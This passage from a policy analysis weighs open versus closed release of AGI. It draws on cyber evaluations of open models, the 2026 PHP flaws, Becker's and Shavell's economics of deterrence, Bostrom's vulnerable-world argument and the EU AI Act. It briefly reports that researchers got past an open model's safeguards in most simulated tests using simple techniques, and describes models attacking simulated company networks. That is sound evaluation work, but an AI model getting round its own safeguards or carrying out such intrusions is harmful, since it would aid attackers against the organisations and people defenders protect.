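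Most break-ins do limited damage, however. Suppose attackers make 200 attempts and defenders stop 99% of them. If the attackers are thieves, about two attempts succeed, and losses are 1% of what they would have been without the defenses. If they are trying to start a pandemic, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 87%, and one may be enough for disaster. The earlier invented estimate, in which a 31% cut in successful attacks offset the effect of release, therefore fits hacking better than biology. But a hack that shut down a power grid in winter could also kill many people before engineers restored it.

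Amodei's claim about slow defence fits the Covid-19 pandemic fairly well. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorised a vaccine that December. That was faster than the years Amodei spoke of, but factories still had to make the vaccines and clinics had to give them to people. At the end of 2021, about half the world's population had still not completed a course.

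An epidemic that starts with 100 cases and doubles every week passes 100 million in 20 weeks, long before a new vaccine could arrive. Masks, tests and staying at home would slow it, and some governments already hold smallpox vaccine. But none of these stops an infection as completely as a good patch closes a software flaw.

There is much less evidence that an attacker could act quickly. In the laboratory trial of novices, AI models from mid-2025 did not measurably increase the share who completed the core steps for making a virus. Montague argues that even a superintelligence couldn't tell how well a new germ would spread without large tests. Amodei was talking about what future models may be able to do, so neither point refutes him.

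If Amodei is right about attackers, giving everyone the same AGI would not close the gap between attackers and defenders. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, so an AGI could have saved little time on the design. It might have shortened the trials or made the factories more efficient, but people would still have had to get vaccinated.

### How much time closure buys

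Keeping a model closed gives defenders time to prepare, but it doesn't protect anyone permanently, because another developer may publish one that is just as good. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put that preparation time at four to seven months for hacking abilities.

AISI gave open and closed models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code, with five attempts at each. Eighteen tasks suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 someone with one to three years in the field, 19 someone with three to ten years, and eight an expert with more than ten. For each open model, AISI then found the earlier closed model with the most similar success rate and measured the time between the two releases. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both about four months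 older, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also put the models in simulated company networks. In one, called The Last Ones, a model starts with access to the network and has to complete a 32-step attack across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and a weaker closed model than Opus 4.5.

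AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has far fewer of them. A model may also get stuck because it plans badly over long periods, not because it lacks hacking skill. No one defended the simulated networks, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-guarded company.

The open models cost less to use than closed models of similar ability. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run in a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28 on the short tasks that both always solved. Defenders save money too, but an attacker can make about 45 times as many attempts at these tasks for the same money and needs only one to succeed.

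Open models improved again within weeks. AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 in July, and CAISI (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test of 41 flaws in the software that runs programs inside Chrome, it never managed to run code of its choice, while the strongest closed models did so for about half the flaws.

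GLM-5.3 followed in August. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) ranks it first among open models on an index of hacking ability. Anthropic tested it on the same 41 Chrome flaws, with 410 attempts. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack 50 times, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April.

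| Test | Open model | Closed models it roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Anthropic's Chrome test, in Kumari | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | About 5 months |
| Barry, combined index | GLM-5.3 | The best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |

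The estimates agree fairly well, although a single average can hide large differences between tasks. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports a test by the company Vals in which a DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks in simulated company networks. OpenAI's most advanced hacking model, which it offers only to trusted partners, completed 81%. The gap was clearer on harder work. The security company Hacktron asked models to adapt a working attack on PHP, the language behind most websites, to a new target. Leading closed models did so in hours, but none of the open models it tested succeeded.

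These lags may not apply to AGI. The first developer to build AGI might use it to improve its next system faster than rivals could catch up, or a rival might steal the weights within weeks.

### Letting defenders go first

A developer can use the delay to give a dangerous model to defenders first. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that "trusted cyber defenders" used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. OpenAI offers its models' strongest hacking abilities through a similar programme, Daybreak, and also gave the security firm Calif its leading models as part of an effort called Patch the Planet.

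Both companies make organisations register before using their most capable hacking models. The companies therefore decide who gets help first, and they may leave out the people who need it most. In July, the safeguards on Anthropic's models blocked investigators at Hugging Face, which hosts much of the world's open AI. A month earlier, the US government's export order had temporarily barred all foreign users from Mythos 5, however trustworthy they were. People can also get around access restrictions, as one group did when it reached Mythos Preview through a contractor on the day the model launched.

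Defenders still had to repair the 10,000 vulnerabilities they found. At 400 a week, that would take 25 weeks, about a month longer than the interval between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. At 200 a week, it would take nearly a year. Both rates are invented to illustrate how a few months could be enough for a well-staffed company but not for a volunteer project.

#### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Even when defenders have the better model, a patch can take weeks to arrive, as happened with PHP. In early August, Calif's researchers used OpenAI's tools and their own expertise to find serious flaws in PHP, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. Researchers had known about some of the underlying weaknesses since 2024 but had judged them too complex to exploit. The patch came out on 21 October, about 11 weeks after the discovery.

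Details of the attack leaked before the patch was ready. Sundararajan writes in *Black October* that volunteers did much of the repair work and that the patch did not cover older versions of PHP. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, saw tens of thousands of attempted attacks in 45 minutes, and eventually millions. Britain took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution while staff installed updates.

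The defences worked better than you would expect from those numbers. Cloudflare deployed protection about nine hours before the public announcement. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* says that attempts were widespread but confirmed break-ins were much rarer. The worst case it describes is a campaign that took control of 24 firewalls, two of them at an organisation linked to the US government. Investigators found signs that the attackers had used AI tools, but no direct evidence that AI had written the attack.

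The episode is poor evidence that open models caused a wave of attacks, because defenders found the flaws with the help of closed models and attackers learned of them through a leak. But it shows that early access can create danger as well as remove it, since every discovery is useful to whoever learns of it before users patch their computers. A capable open model makes this worse by helping less skilled attackers use the information.

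#### Were five months enough?

A few weeks before the PHP flaws became public, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, he wrote, and little seemed to have changed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by this view but was nervous about it. He no longer felt sure that "fine" described an expensive and turbulent change in how people maintain software. He pointed out that an attacker who has found a flaw in Firefox must still get victims to visit a malicious page.

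The absence of a catastrophe after GLM-5.3 doesn't show what would have happened if an equally capable open model had been released in April. Defenders had used Mythos Preview for about five months by the time an open model caught up, and without that work the damage might have been worse or much the same. A better test would compare attacks on software that Glasswing's members repaired with attacks on software they never examined, but nobody has published such a comparison.

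Defenders had a much shorter head start with GLM-5.3. Z.ai delayed publishing the model's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it. Fasano and colleagues got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests using simple techniques, but they accept that the model can also help defenders. At 4 bits per parameter, its 320 billion parameters fit on a single B300 GPU, so both hospitals and criminals could run it.

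An AGI could make early access more useful in computer security because it could write and test patches as well as find flaws. A developer might therefore give it to the maintainers of important software first and consider publishing it only after most users had installed the fixes. For this to work, the developer would have to include volunteers like those who repaired PHP and give them enough computing power.

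The same few months would do much less to prevent a pandemic, since scientists can't make a matched vaccine for a virus that nobody has designed yet. Governments could stockpile masks and start improving ventilation and building vaccine factories, but much of that work would take years. If tests showed that an AGI could guide someone through making a pandemic virus, a short head start for defenders wouldn't justify publishing it.

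## Is it better to outlaw harmful acts than to restrict the tool?

A developer may have good reasons to keep an AGI closed, but those reasons may not justify a law requiring it. Lawmakers could allow publication and punish anyone who uses an AGI to steal, spy or kill. Programmers have argued about a similar choice when writing software licences, and economists have worked out when the threat of punishment is enough to deter harm.

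### The argument for leaving the tool alone

People use general tools mostly for lawful purposes, and they would ask an AGI to write programs, translate contracts or study diseases far more often than to plan a crime. Restricting the tool burdens all its users, and the law-abiding most, because offenders ignore the restriction. The law can instead punish the harm directly. Fraud is a crime whether the offender used a letter, a telephone or an AGI, so legislators don't need a new law for each invention or a legal definition of AGI.

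This argument depends heavily on the size of the harm. Suppose 100 million people use an AGI and 10,000 of them are criminals. A restriction that costs each user $100 a year costs $10 billion a year overall. If it stops half the criminals, society pays $2 million a year for each one stopped. That is too much to stop a typical romance scammer, but well worth paying to stop somebody who would otherwise start a pandemic.

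Two well-known AI researchers made the same argument in 2024, when California was considering a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, said that governments should regulate applications rather than the technology itself. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, agreed and warned that making developers liable for what other people build would stop development. Meta had a stake in the matter because it was giving away its Llama models.

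Regulating applications differs somewhat from punishing harmful acts, because a regulator can prevent harm by inspecting a medical product before anyone sells it. That works for companies that want to sell something openly, but not for terrorists, who won't seek approval. The motor comparison also fits an AGI less well than it fits earlier software, because an engineer has to design the bomb around the motor, while an AGI could do much of the design work itself.

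### Stallman and the freedom to run a program

In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, Richard Stallman, founder of the free software movement, argues against software licences that ban certain uses. He defends what he calls freedom 0, the freedom to run a program for any purpose. The GNU Project's *Essays and Articles* page dates the essay to 2012.

He argues that a licence condition against fraud adds nothing where fraud is already a crime. A condition against torture would fail because only the state can enforce a licence, and a state that wants to torture people will ignore the licence or have the lawsuit dismissed on national security grounds. He adds that businesses with strong lobbies can find legal excuses.

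Stallman also worries that such conditions would multiply if they did work, because developers disagree about what is wrong. One might ban use in meat processing and another use by armies. An operating system contains hundreds of components, and a user would have to check the licence of each one before starting a task. He expects most people would switch to proprietary software instead. He also thinks developers should not have this power at all, just as a pen maker should not decide what people write, even if somebody uses the pen to order a dissident's torture.

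His case against licences is strong, but it doesn't easily apply to a law against publishing an AGI. A single public law would not produce hundreds of conflicting conditions. The pen comparison also leaves out how much a tool adds to its user's abilities. A pen adds almost nothing to a torturer's, whereas an AGI might supply the skill that a would-be poisoner lacks. His torture example also counts against laws that ban harmful acts, since a government that ignores a licence can ignore its own criminal law.

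Stallman does allow developers one kind of control, in that they can leave out features they disapprove of. Moonshot used roughly this freedom when it cut material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training. The developer of an AGI would have less of this freedom, because it could leave few abilities out of a system that can do most intellectual work.

### Licences that bar harmful uses

The open-source movement wrote a similar rule into its definition of an open-source licence. The sixth criterion in the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) says that a licence must not stop anyone from using the program in a particular field, such as business or genetic research. The stated reason is that the initiative wanted companies to join in and feared licences that would shut them out. The notes on this criterion don't discuss criminals or armies.

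The fifth criterion of the Open Source Definition forbids discrimination against any person or group. A licence may warn people about export restrictions and remind them to obey the law, but it may not include those restrictions itself. A developer therefore can't use the licence to exclude terrorists or a hostile government and still call the result open source, which leaves it to the law to stop them.

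Some developers have tried to do that job themselves. In 2006 the makers of GPU, a program that joined many people's computers into one computing network, added a clause to its licence to prevent military use. The clause was based on the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not harm a person. Users could not run or modify the program to harm anyone, "nor through inaction permit any human being to be harmed". Free Software Magazine's *Can the Terms of the GPL Prevent GNU/Linux being used for War?* notes that the developers admitted this broke the sixth criterion.

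In an article on Linux.com, Gasperson reported that one of the two lead developers, Tiziano Mengotti, knew people might call the clause too idealistic. Mengotti pointed to amateur radio, where almost every operator obeys the ban on commercial use. But radio operators need a government licence that they can lose, and other people can hear them transmit, whereas outsiders can't detect an army running a program on its own machines. The other lead developer, Rene Tegel, was unsure that such a clause belonged in a licence, and recalled that armies had freed his country, the Netherlands, from the Nazis.

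Opinions differed on whether a court would enforce the clause. Boing Boing's *Adding Asimov's First Law to the GPL* (2006) doubted it, since the wording would apply to someone who put the software in a pacemaker that later failed because of a bug. Stallman opposed the clause but told Gasperson that it was not "entirely vacuous" and that people could not treat it as legally void. In his later essay, he wrote that it was unclear whether such conditions were enforceable, because free software licences are based on copyright and banning uses stretches what copyright allows.

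A narrower clause avoids the pacemaker problem but can exclude the wrong people. *Civil Software Licenses*, by Jaeger and Geiger, offers a family of licences that forbid the use of software in weapons and require anyone who modifies the software to pass on the same terms. The licences also bar any body "legally authorized to initiate force against persons", which, read literally, includes the police. If an AGI were released on these terms, detectives investigating fraud would probably comply and not use it, while the fraudsters would ignore the licence.

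Meta's ban on military use of Llama didn't stop the Chinese army researchers who built ChatBIT, and no Chinese court was likely to enforce it. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors, so the terms also depend on what the company wants at the time. Whether copyright protects a model's weights is unsettled, since a machine learned them rather than a person writing them. If it doesn't, Meta would have to rely on contract law, which may not bind someone who got a copy from a third party.

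A use restriction can bind companies that a developer could sue, and it may also express a conviction. Russ Nelson, a founding board member of the Open Source Initiative, told Gasperson that as a pacifist he sympathised with GPU's developers, and that people who oppose war sometimes act knowing the act will have no effect. That may be a good reason to write such a clause, but a developer should not count on it to prevent misuse of an AGI.

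### When does punishment deter?

If licences can't do the work, criminal law has to. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treats an offender as someone weighing costs and benefits. A person commits an offence if it promises more than he could get by spending the time and money in another way. Becker, an economist at the University of Chicago, wrote the value of an offence as

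expected utility = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here p is the chance of conviction, Y is what the offender gets from the crime, including any pleasure in it, and f is the punishment expressed in money. U measures how much the offender values each outcome. For a prison sentence, f is the offender's lost earnings plus the value the offender puts on freedom.

The threat of punishment deters someone who is indifferent to risk when the chance of punishment times the penalty exceeds the gain. Suppose a fraud brings in $1 million more than honest work would, and the penalty is as bad for the offender as losing $5 million. The threat then works only if the chance of punishment is above 20%. At 30%, the expected penalty is $1.5 million, which exceeds the gain, but at 10% it is only $500,000.

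Open release could itself push an offender across that line, because the police would lose the developer's logs. If that cut the chance of punishment from 30% to 10%, a law that had deterred the gang would no longer do so. Legislators would have to raise the penalty above $10 million to restore the deterrent.

Harsher penalties may be a poor substitute for a higher chance of conviction. Becker repeats judges' common observation that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the sentence, and cites studies of seven serious crimes in American states that usually found the same. In his model, this means that offenders on balance like taking risks. Longer sentences also cost money, which may be better spent on police who catch more offenders.

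Catching people is expensive, however, and Becker doesn't think society should try to catch everyone. He looks for the policy that makes the total loss as small as possible:

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b × p × f × O

O is the number of offences, D the net damage they do, and C the cost of catching and convicting offenders. The last term is the cost of punishment, where b converts the cost to the offender into the cost to society. Fines cost society almost nothing, because someone else receives the money, while prisons need buildings and guards. At some point another police officer costs more than the crimes he would prevent, so some crime goes unprevented. People can live with that for shoplifting or small frauds, but not when a single offence could kill millions.

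An AGI could also let criminals split a large theft into many that are too small to investigate individually. If a gang used it to steal $200 from each of 100,000 people, it would take $20 million, but no single theft would justify a week of a detective's time. The police would first have to connect the cases. They could use an AGI for that, so this is one area where giving defenders access might raise the chance of catching offenders.

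### Four tests for acting earlier

Lawmakers can use Becker's rule to work out how strong a threat has to be. Steven Shavell, a law professor at Harvard, studied when they should stop relying on threats. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares lawsuits after an accident with safety rules before one. It identifies four factors that determine which is better: who knows more about the danger, whether the person responsible can pay for the harm, whether that person might escape a lawsuit, and what each method costs to run. *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) extends the comparison to other methods, including criminal law.

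Shavell (2003) gives the fullest explanation in a later book chapter, *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, which distinguishes three points at which the law can intervene. It can prevent an act (fencing a reservoir), punish a dangerous act whether or not it hurts anyone (fining a hotel that has no sprinklers), or respond only after harm occurs (making a driver pay for a crash).

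The less the state knows compared with the people it regulates, the later it should intervene. If officials can't tell whether someone carrying a gun will threaten anyone, Shavell suggests, it may be best to punish only those who brandish their guns. This supports act-based rules for an AGI, since the state can't know what 100 million users intend. But he concludes that the state should intervene earlier when it knows more than users do, as when it has learned that an insecticide causes cancer and they haven't. A government would have this kind of knowledge if its tests showed that an AGI could guide someone through making a pandemic virus.

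A fine can't take more than the offender has. Shavell gives the example of an act that gains the offender 50 and has a 10% chance of causing 1,000 of harm. If he pays only when harm occurs, he must have at least 500 for the fine to deter him, because 10% of 500 is 50. If the law fines him 100 for the act itself, he needs only 50. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) calls people who can't pay in full "judgment proof" and points out that companies can be too.

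The threat of liability could easily fail to deter an AGI developer, because the damage could exceed what the company is able to pay. Suppose, using invented figures, that publishing would earn a company $2 billion, with a 1% chance that somebody uses the system to do $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the company should not publish. But if it has assets of $50 billion and has to pay only after a disaster, its expected bill is 1% of that, or $500 million, and publishing still looks profitable. A charge of just over $2 billion on release would make publishing unprofitable. A court might well refuse to blame the developer for a stranger's crime, which would weaken the threat of liability further.

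Shavell says a fence may work better than a penalty when people who pollute a reservoir are hard to catch. Running a private copy of an AGI leaves no record with its developer, so the case for acting before harm occurs is stronger for an open release than for a hosted service. This depends on the crime, because a kidnapper who used an AGI to plan the kidnapping still has to collect the ransom and risks being caught then.

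Preventing harm sometimes costs less than watching for it, as a fence costs less than guards. In other cases prevention costs more, which is why police fine bad drivers instead of putting an officer in every car. Checking a handful of developers before they publish an AGI would probably cost less than watching everyone who has downloaded it. The checks have to come before release, because nobody can restrict copies that are already on strangers' computers.

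These tests rarely all give the same answer. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) found that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk as much as it should, because regulators know too little, and people who expect to escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay take too little care. Using both is generally better. A government could therefore require tests before an AGI's release and still prosecute people who misuse it.

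### People whom no penalty deters

Becker and Shavell model offenders who want something that a penalty can outweigh. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom considers people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual". Their motives might include hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity about what would happen. He argues that for a sufficiently destructive technology, deterrence would be inadequate even if the police were certain to catch every attacker.

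Bostrom illustrates this by imagining that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Destroying a city would still be a serious crime, but he thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred. If each of them destroyed a city, civilisation would not survive. He hypothesises that technology will at some point make such devastation extremely likely, unless states become far better at preventing crimes and at cooperating with one another. He leaves open whether this is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

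The danger depends on both how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same five could make a germ that kills billions, only one such group would have to succeed for billions to die. Earlier estimates of misuse treated small groups as a minor part of the total because each did limited harm, which would be badly wrong if a small group could make such a germ.

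Suppose 100 million people have an AGI and one in a million of them, or 100 people, can't be deterred. If each of those 100 has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the expected number of disasters is one, and the chance of at least one is 63%. The table shows what different controls would do. All its inputs are invented.

| Situation | Undeterrable people with the AGI | Chance that each succeeds | Disasters expected | Chance of at least one |
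|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 100 | 1% | 1 | 63% |
| Access to the AGI cut by nine-tenths | 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 10% |
| Materials harder to get | 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 10% |
| Both controls | 10 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 1% |

A longer prison sentence would not change any of these rows. Restricting the AGI helps a lot, but in this example making the materials ten times harder to use helps just as much, without taking the AGI from anyone. The second row is optimistic because it assumes that the ten people who keep access are no more capable than the ninety who lose it. The people who got round the rule would probably be the most determined. If those ten each had a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one disaster would be 40%.

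Bostrom expects little benefit from a government reducing the number of people whom the law can't deter. Nobody knows whether a new technology would need one attacker or thousands to cause devastation, so he spreads his estimate over several powers of ten. Halving the number of such people reduces it by only about 0.3 of a power of ten. If the estimate spans six powers of ten, halving the group would prevent devastation in about 5% of cases.

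The argument's weak point is that Bostrom gives no survey or crime statistics to support his figure of one in a million. Someone disturbed enough to want mass death may lack the patience for a long project, and very few past attackers have come close to killing on this scale. But he notes that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and an AGI could supply some of the patience and skill that would-be attackers lack.

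#### Watching everybody instead

Besides threatening punishment, laws against harmful acts usually cover attempts and conspiracies, so the police can arrest a plotter before anyone dies if they notice the preparations. In the example above, catching nine plotters out of ten in time would reduce the expected number of disasters to 0.1.

Bostrom describes what it might take to notice nearly all harmful acts. Everyone would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software would analyse the recordings as they came in and pass anything suspicious to an officer. He estimates that at about $140 a person each year, this would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output. He doesn't recommend it outright, and he warns that such a system could protect despotic governments from rebellion. He adds that a state could not build it overnight, while a dangerous discovery might give only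 days of warning.

People often defend laws against harmful acts as less intrusive than restrictions on tools, and for ordinary crime they usually are. But when attacks can't be deterred, a society that lets everyone have a dangerous tool may have to monitor everyone. Given what a government could do with an AGI and a complete record of its citizens' lives, limiting publication could take away less freedom.

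### Four kinds of misuse

The tests give different answers for different crimes. The entries below are judgements, not measurements.

| Misuse | Does the offender fear punishment? | Can the state catch the offender? | What fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Yes, since money is the aim | Often at home, seldom abroad | Punish the act and watch payments |
| Hacking | Usually, except for foreign states | Seldom | Punish the act, with a delay before release so that defenders can patch |
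| Mass-casualty attack | Perhaps not at all | Too late, unless the police notice the preparations | Prevent it by controlling materials and, if the danger is great enough, the AGI |
| Corporate abuse | Yes | Yes, if someone can see the records | Punish the act and inspect the company |

Becker's approach suits fraudsters well because they respond to financial incentives and most of their individual crimes do limited damage. But many work abroad, where the victims' police can't arrest them. Restricting an AGI might slow them down, but they can already commit fraud with hosted services and existing models. A bank that delays a suspicious transfer can protect the victim whichever model the fraudsters use.

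Hacking and fixing security flaws require much the same skills, so a permanent restriction would also hurt defenders. A delay would hurt them much less, and it would help them if they got the model first and fixed flaws before the weights were released.

Punishment after a mass-casualty attack comes far too late, and compensation would be meaningless. All four of Shavell's criteria point towards prevention here, provided that testing shows an AGI can substantially help attackers. Without that evidence, the state would be banning a tool on a guess, and Shavell gives good reasons for regulators who know little to wait.

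Outlawing harmful acts can deter a company from using its AGI to rig prices or spy on its own workers, because a company has an address, assets and employees who might testify. If it stands to gain $1 million and fears a 30% chance of a $5 million fine, the expected fine is $1.5 million, so it should obey the law. A ban on publishing AGI would not stop this kind of abuse and could make it worse by leaving the company with a tool that nobody else has. The law would also need inspectors who can see the company's records, since otherwise the chance of punishment might be close to zero. And punishment works only as long as courts can enforce their rulings against the company, which they may not be able to do if it has the only AGI.

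### How restrictions on the tool fail

Bostrom's own story of the easy nuclear bomb shows how badly a ban can fail to contain dangerous knowledge. He imagines the American government closing its physics departments to keep the method secret. Students guess at the reason, and some of them work it out. Physicists have to explain what is dangerous about the research to warn colleagues away from it. Careless staff talk, spies carry the secret abroad, and scientists in other countries discover the method too.

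An AGI would be easier to contain at first than an idea, because building one takes far more money and hardware. The number of developers matters most. As a made-up example, suppose three developers could publish an AGI and each had a 90% chance of obeying a rule against it in a given year. There would be a 73% chance that nobody published that year. With ten developers, the chance falls to 35%. A rule might therefore hold while AGI is rare and fail once many companies can build one. Even a rule that eventually failed could give defenders more time.

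Restrictions can also protect the companies that already lead. If a safety test costs $50 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue can pay for it with half a percent of that revenue, while a university can't afford it. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting weaker models or paying for the tests, but some of it will remain because the purpose of the rule is to limit who has the most capable systems. A government that grants licences could also favour its friends.

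The amount of surveillance needed to restrict the tool depends on what the rule covers. A rule against publishing a model's weights requires officials to watch a few developers. A rule against possessing them requires police to search private computers for a file that fits on a small drive. An intermediate option is for companies that rent out servers to check who their largest customers are. So a government that wants to limit the tool without watching the whole population has to act before the weights are public.

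### Encryption and pathogens

In the early 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption software, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them, by classing it as a weapon. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for years and then dropped the case. Supporters also printed the program's code in books, which they could legally export, and people overseas scanned it into their computers. By 2000 the government had largely given up controlling the publication of encryption code.

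Encryption fits the argument for act-based rules almost perfectly, because it is mainly defensive and a criminal who uses it still has to commit a crime that the law can punish. Criminals and terrorists do use it, and the police still complain about it. But the same software protects bank transfers and medical records, and the controls had mostly kept it from honest people.

Governments restrict access to dangerous pathogens rather than only outlawing their misuse. In the United States, a laboratory needs official permission to hold the most dangerous ones, and its staff must pass background checks. Few people have a lawful use for these pathogens, so the restriction burdens few innocent people, and one release of a virus such as smallpox could do enormous harm.

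Even these controls can fail. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an American army laboratory who was authorized to work with anthrax, though he died before any trial. The controls also restrict access to germs more than to knowledge about them. Scientists have published the genetic sequence of the smallpox virus, and in 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had built horsepox, a related virus, from DNA ordered by post.

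An AGI's weights, like encryption code, would be easy to copy, and millions of people would have good uses for them. But nobody could rewrite the weights from a textbook, as programmers could with encryption, so controls on releasing them might last longer. If someone misused an AGI in biology, the possible harm would be closer to that of a pathogen than to that of encryption.

Bostrom would have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, rather than let anyone buy a machine that makes it. Scientists would still get their DNA, and somebody would see what they asked for. A government might apply the same approach to AGI by having it hosted, whereas publishing the weights is like selling everyone the machine. If monitored DNA companies reliably refused dangerous orders, though, an open AGI would also be less dangerous in biology, because an attacker with perfect instructions would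 still need the DNA. Hackers need no such material, so a government that relied on controlling materials would still need software patches and police to deal with hacking.

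## What do current laws forbid, and do they bind states?

Governments already regulate both what people do with AI and the AI itself. They also control some inputs, mainly the chips needed to train and run models. Legislators wrote these rules for current models, but most would also apply to an AGI.

| Rule | Kind | What it limits | Does it bind governments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned practices | Act-based | Uses such as social scoring | Yes, except in military and national security work |
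| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Tool-based | How developers test and document models they offer in Europe | With the same exception |
| US testing framework | Tool-based, voluntary | Nothing, unless a developer takes part | No |
| US chip rule of November 2026 | Input | Chips in data centres that serve companies from China and other listed countries | Foreign governments indirectly, the US government hardly at all |
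| Chinese content rules | Act-based | What public AI services may produce | No, the government applies them to companies |
| China's draft export list | Tool-based | Sending advanced AI technology abroad | No, it gives the government more control |
| Biological and chemical weapons treaties | Act-based and tool-based | Making, holding and using these weapons | Yes |

### The European Union's rules

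The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI regardless of the model used. It forbids using AI to manipulate people in ways likely to cause significant harm, or to build face-recognition databases by collecting photographs indiscriminately from the internet. Some of the bans also apply to officials, who may not score citizens on their social behaviour and then treat them badly in unrelated matters. Police may identify faces live in public places only for a few purposes, such as preventing a terrorist attack, and usually need approval from a judge or an independent authority.

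A company that breaks one of these bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether and how much regulators can fine its public bodies, so a police force might pay much less than a company, or nothing.

The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by armies or private contractors. The main legal reason is that the EU's treaties leave national security to member states. The Act does apply when police use the same system against ordinary crime. But a government that used an AGI to find protest organisers by reading private messages could call the work national security, and opponents would then have to rely on privacy and human rights law.

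The Act's tool-based rules cover general-purpose models, whose developers must write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that publishes the weights and certain other information under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably not qualify, because it requires large commercial hosts to sign a separate agreement.

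An open model loses the exemption if it poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2×10²⁵ for the largest Chinese models, so China's strongest open models are probably near or above the threshold. An AGI would almost certainly be above it. Its developer would have to test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce any serious risks and report serious incidents.

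Of the rules now in force, these duties come closest to requiring tests of every powerful model, open or closed. But developers run the tests themselves, and the Act sets no level of danger at which they must keep the weights private. The European Commission can run its own evaluation and order a developer to withdraw a model. Withdrawing a hosted AGI would cut off European customers, but withdrawing an open one would only stop further downloads from the official page.

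The Act covers foreign developers that offer a model in Europe, even free of charge. A developer could try to avoid it by refusing to license the model to Europeans, as Meta did with some versions of Llama. European companies would probably respect the licence, but a criminal in Europe could still download a copy.

#### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a separate body of 46 countries, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. Countries that join the treaty must keep their public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty does not cover national defence. Countries also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions.

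That last condition gives citizens slightly more than the AI Act does, but the treaty creates no court to enforce it. A person who suspects secret surveillance would have to use the older European Convention on Human Rights. In 2021 its court ruled that Britain's mass interception of communications had violated the rights to privacy and free expression, though the ruling still allows mass interception with strong enough safeguards. The case arose from Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, so the ruling came eight years after the public learned of the programme.

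### The United States

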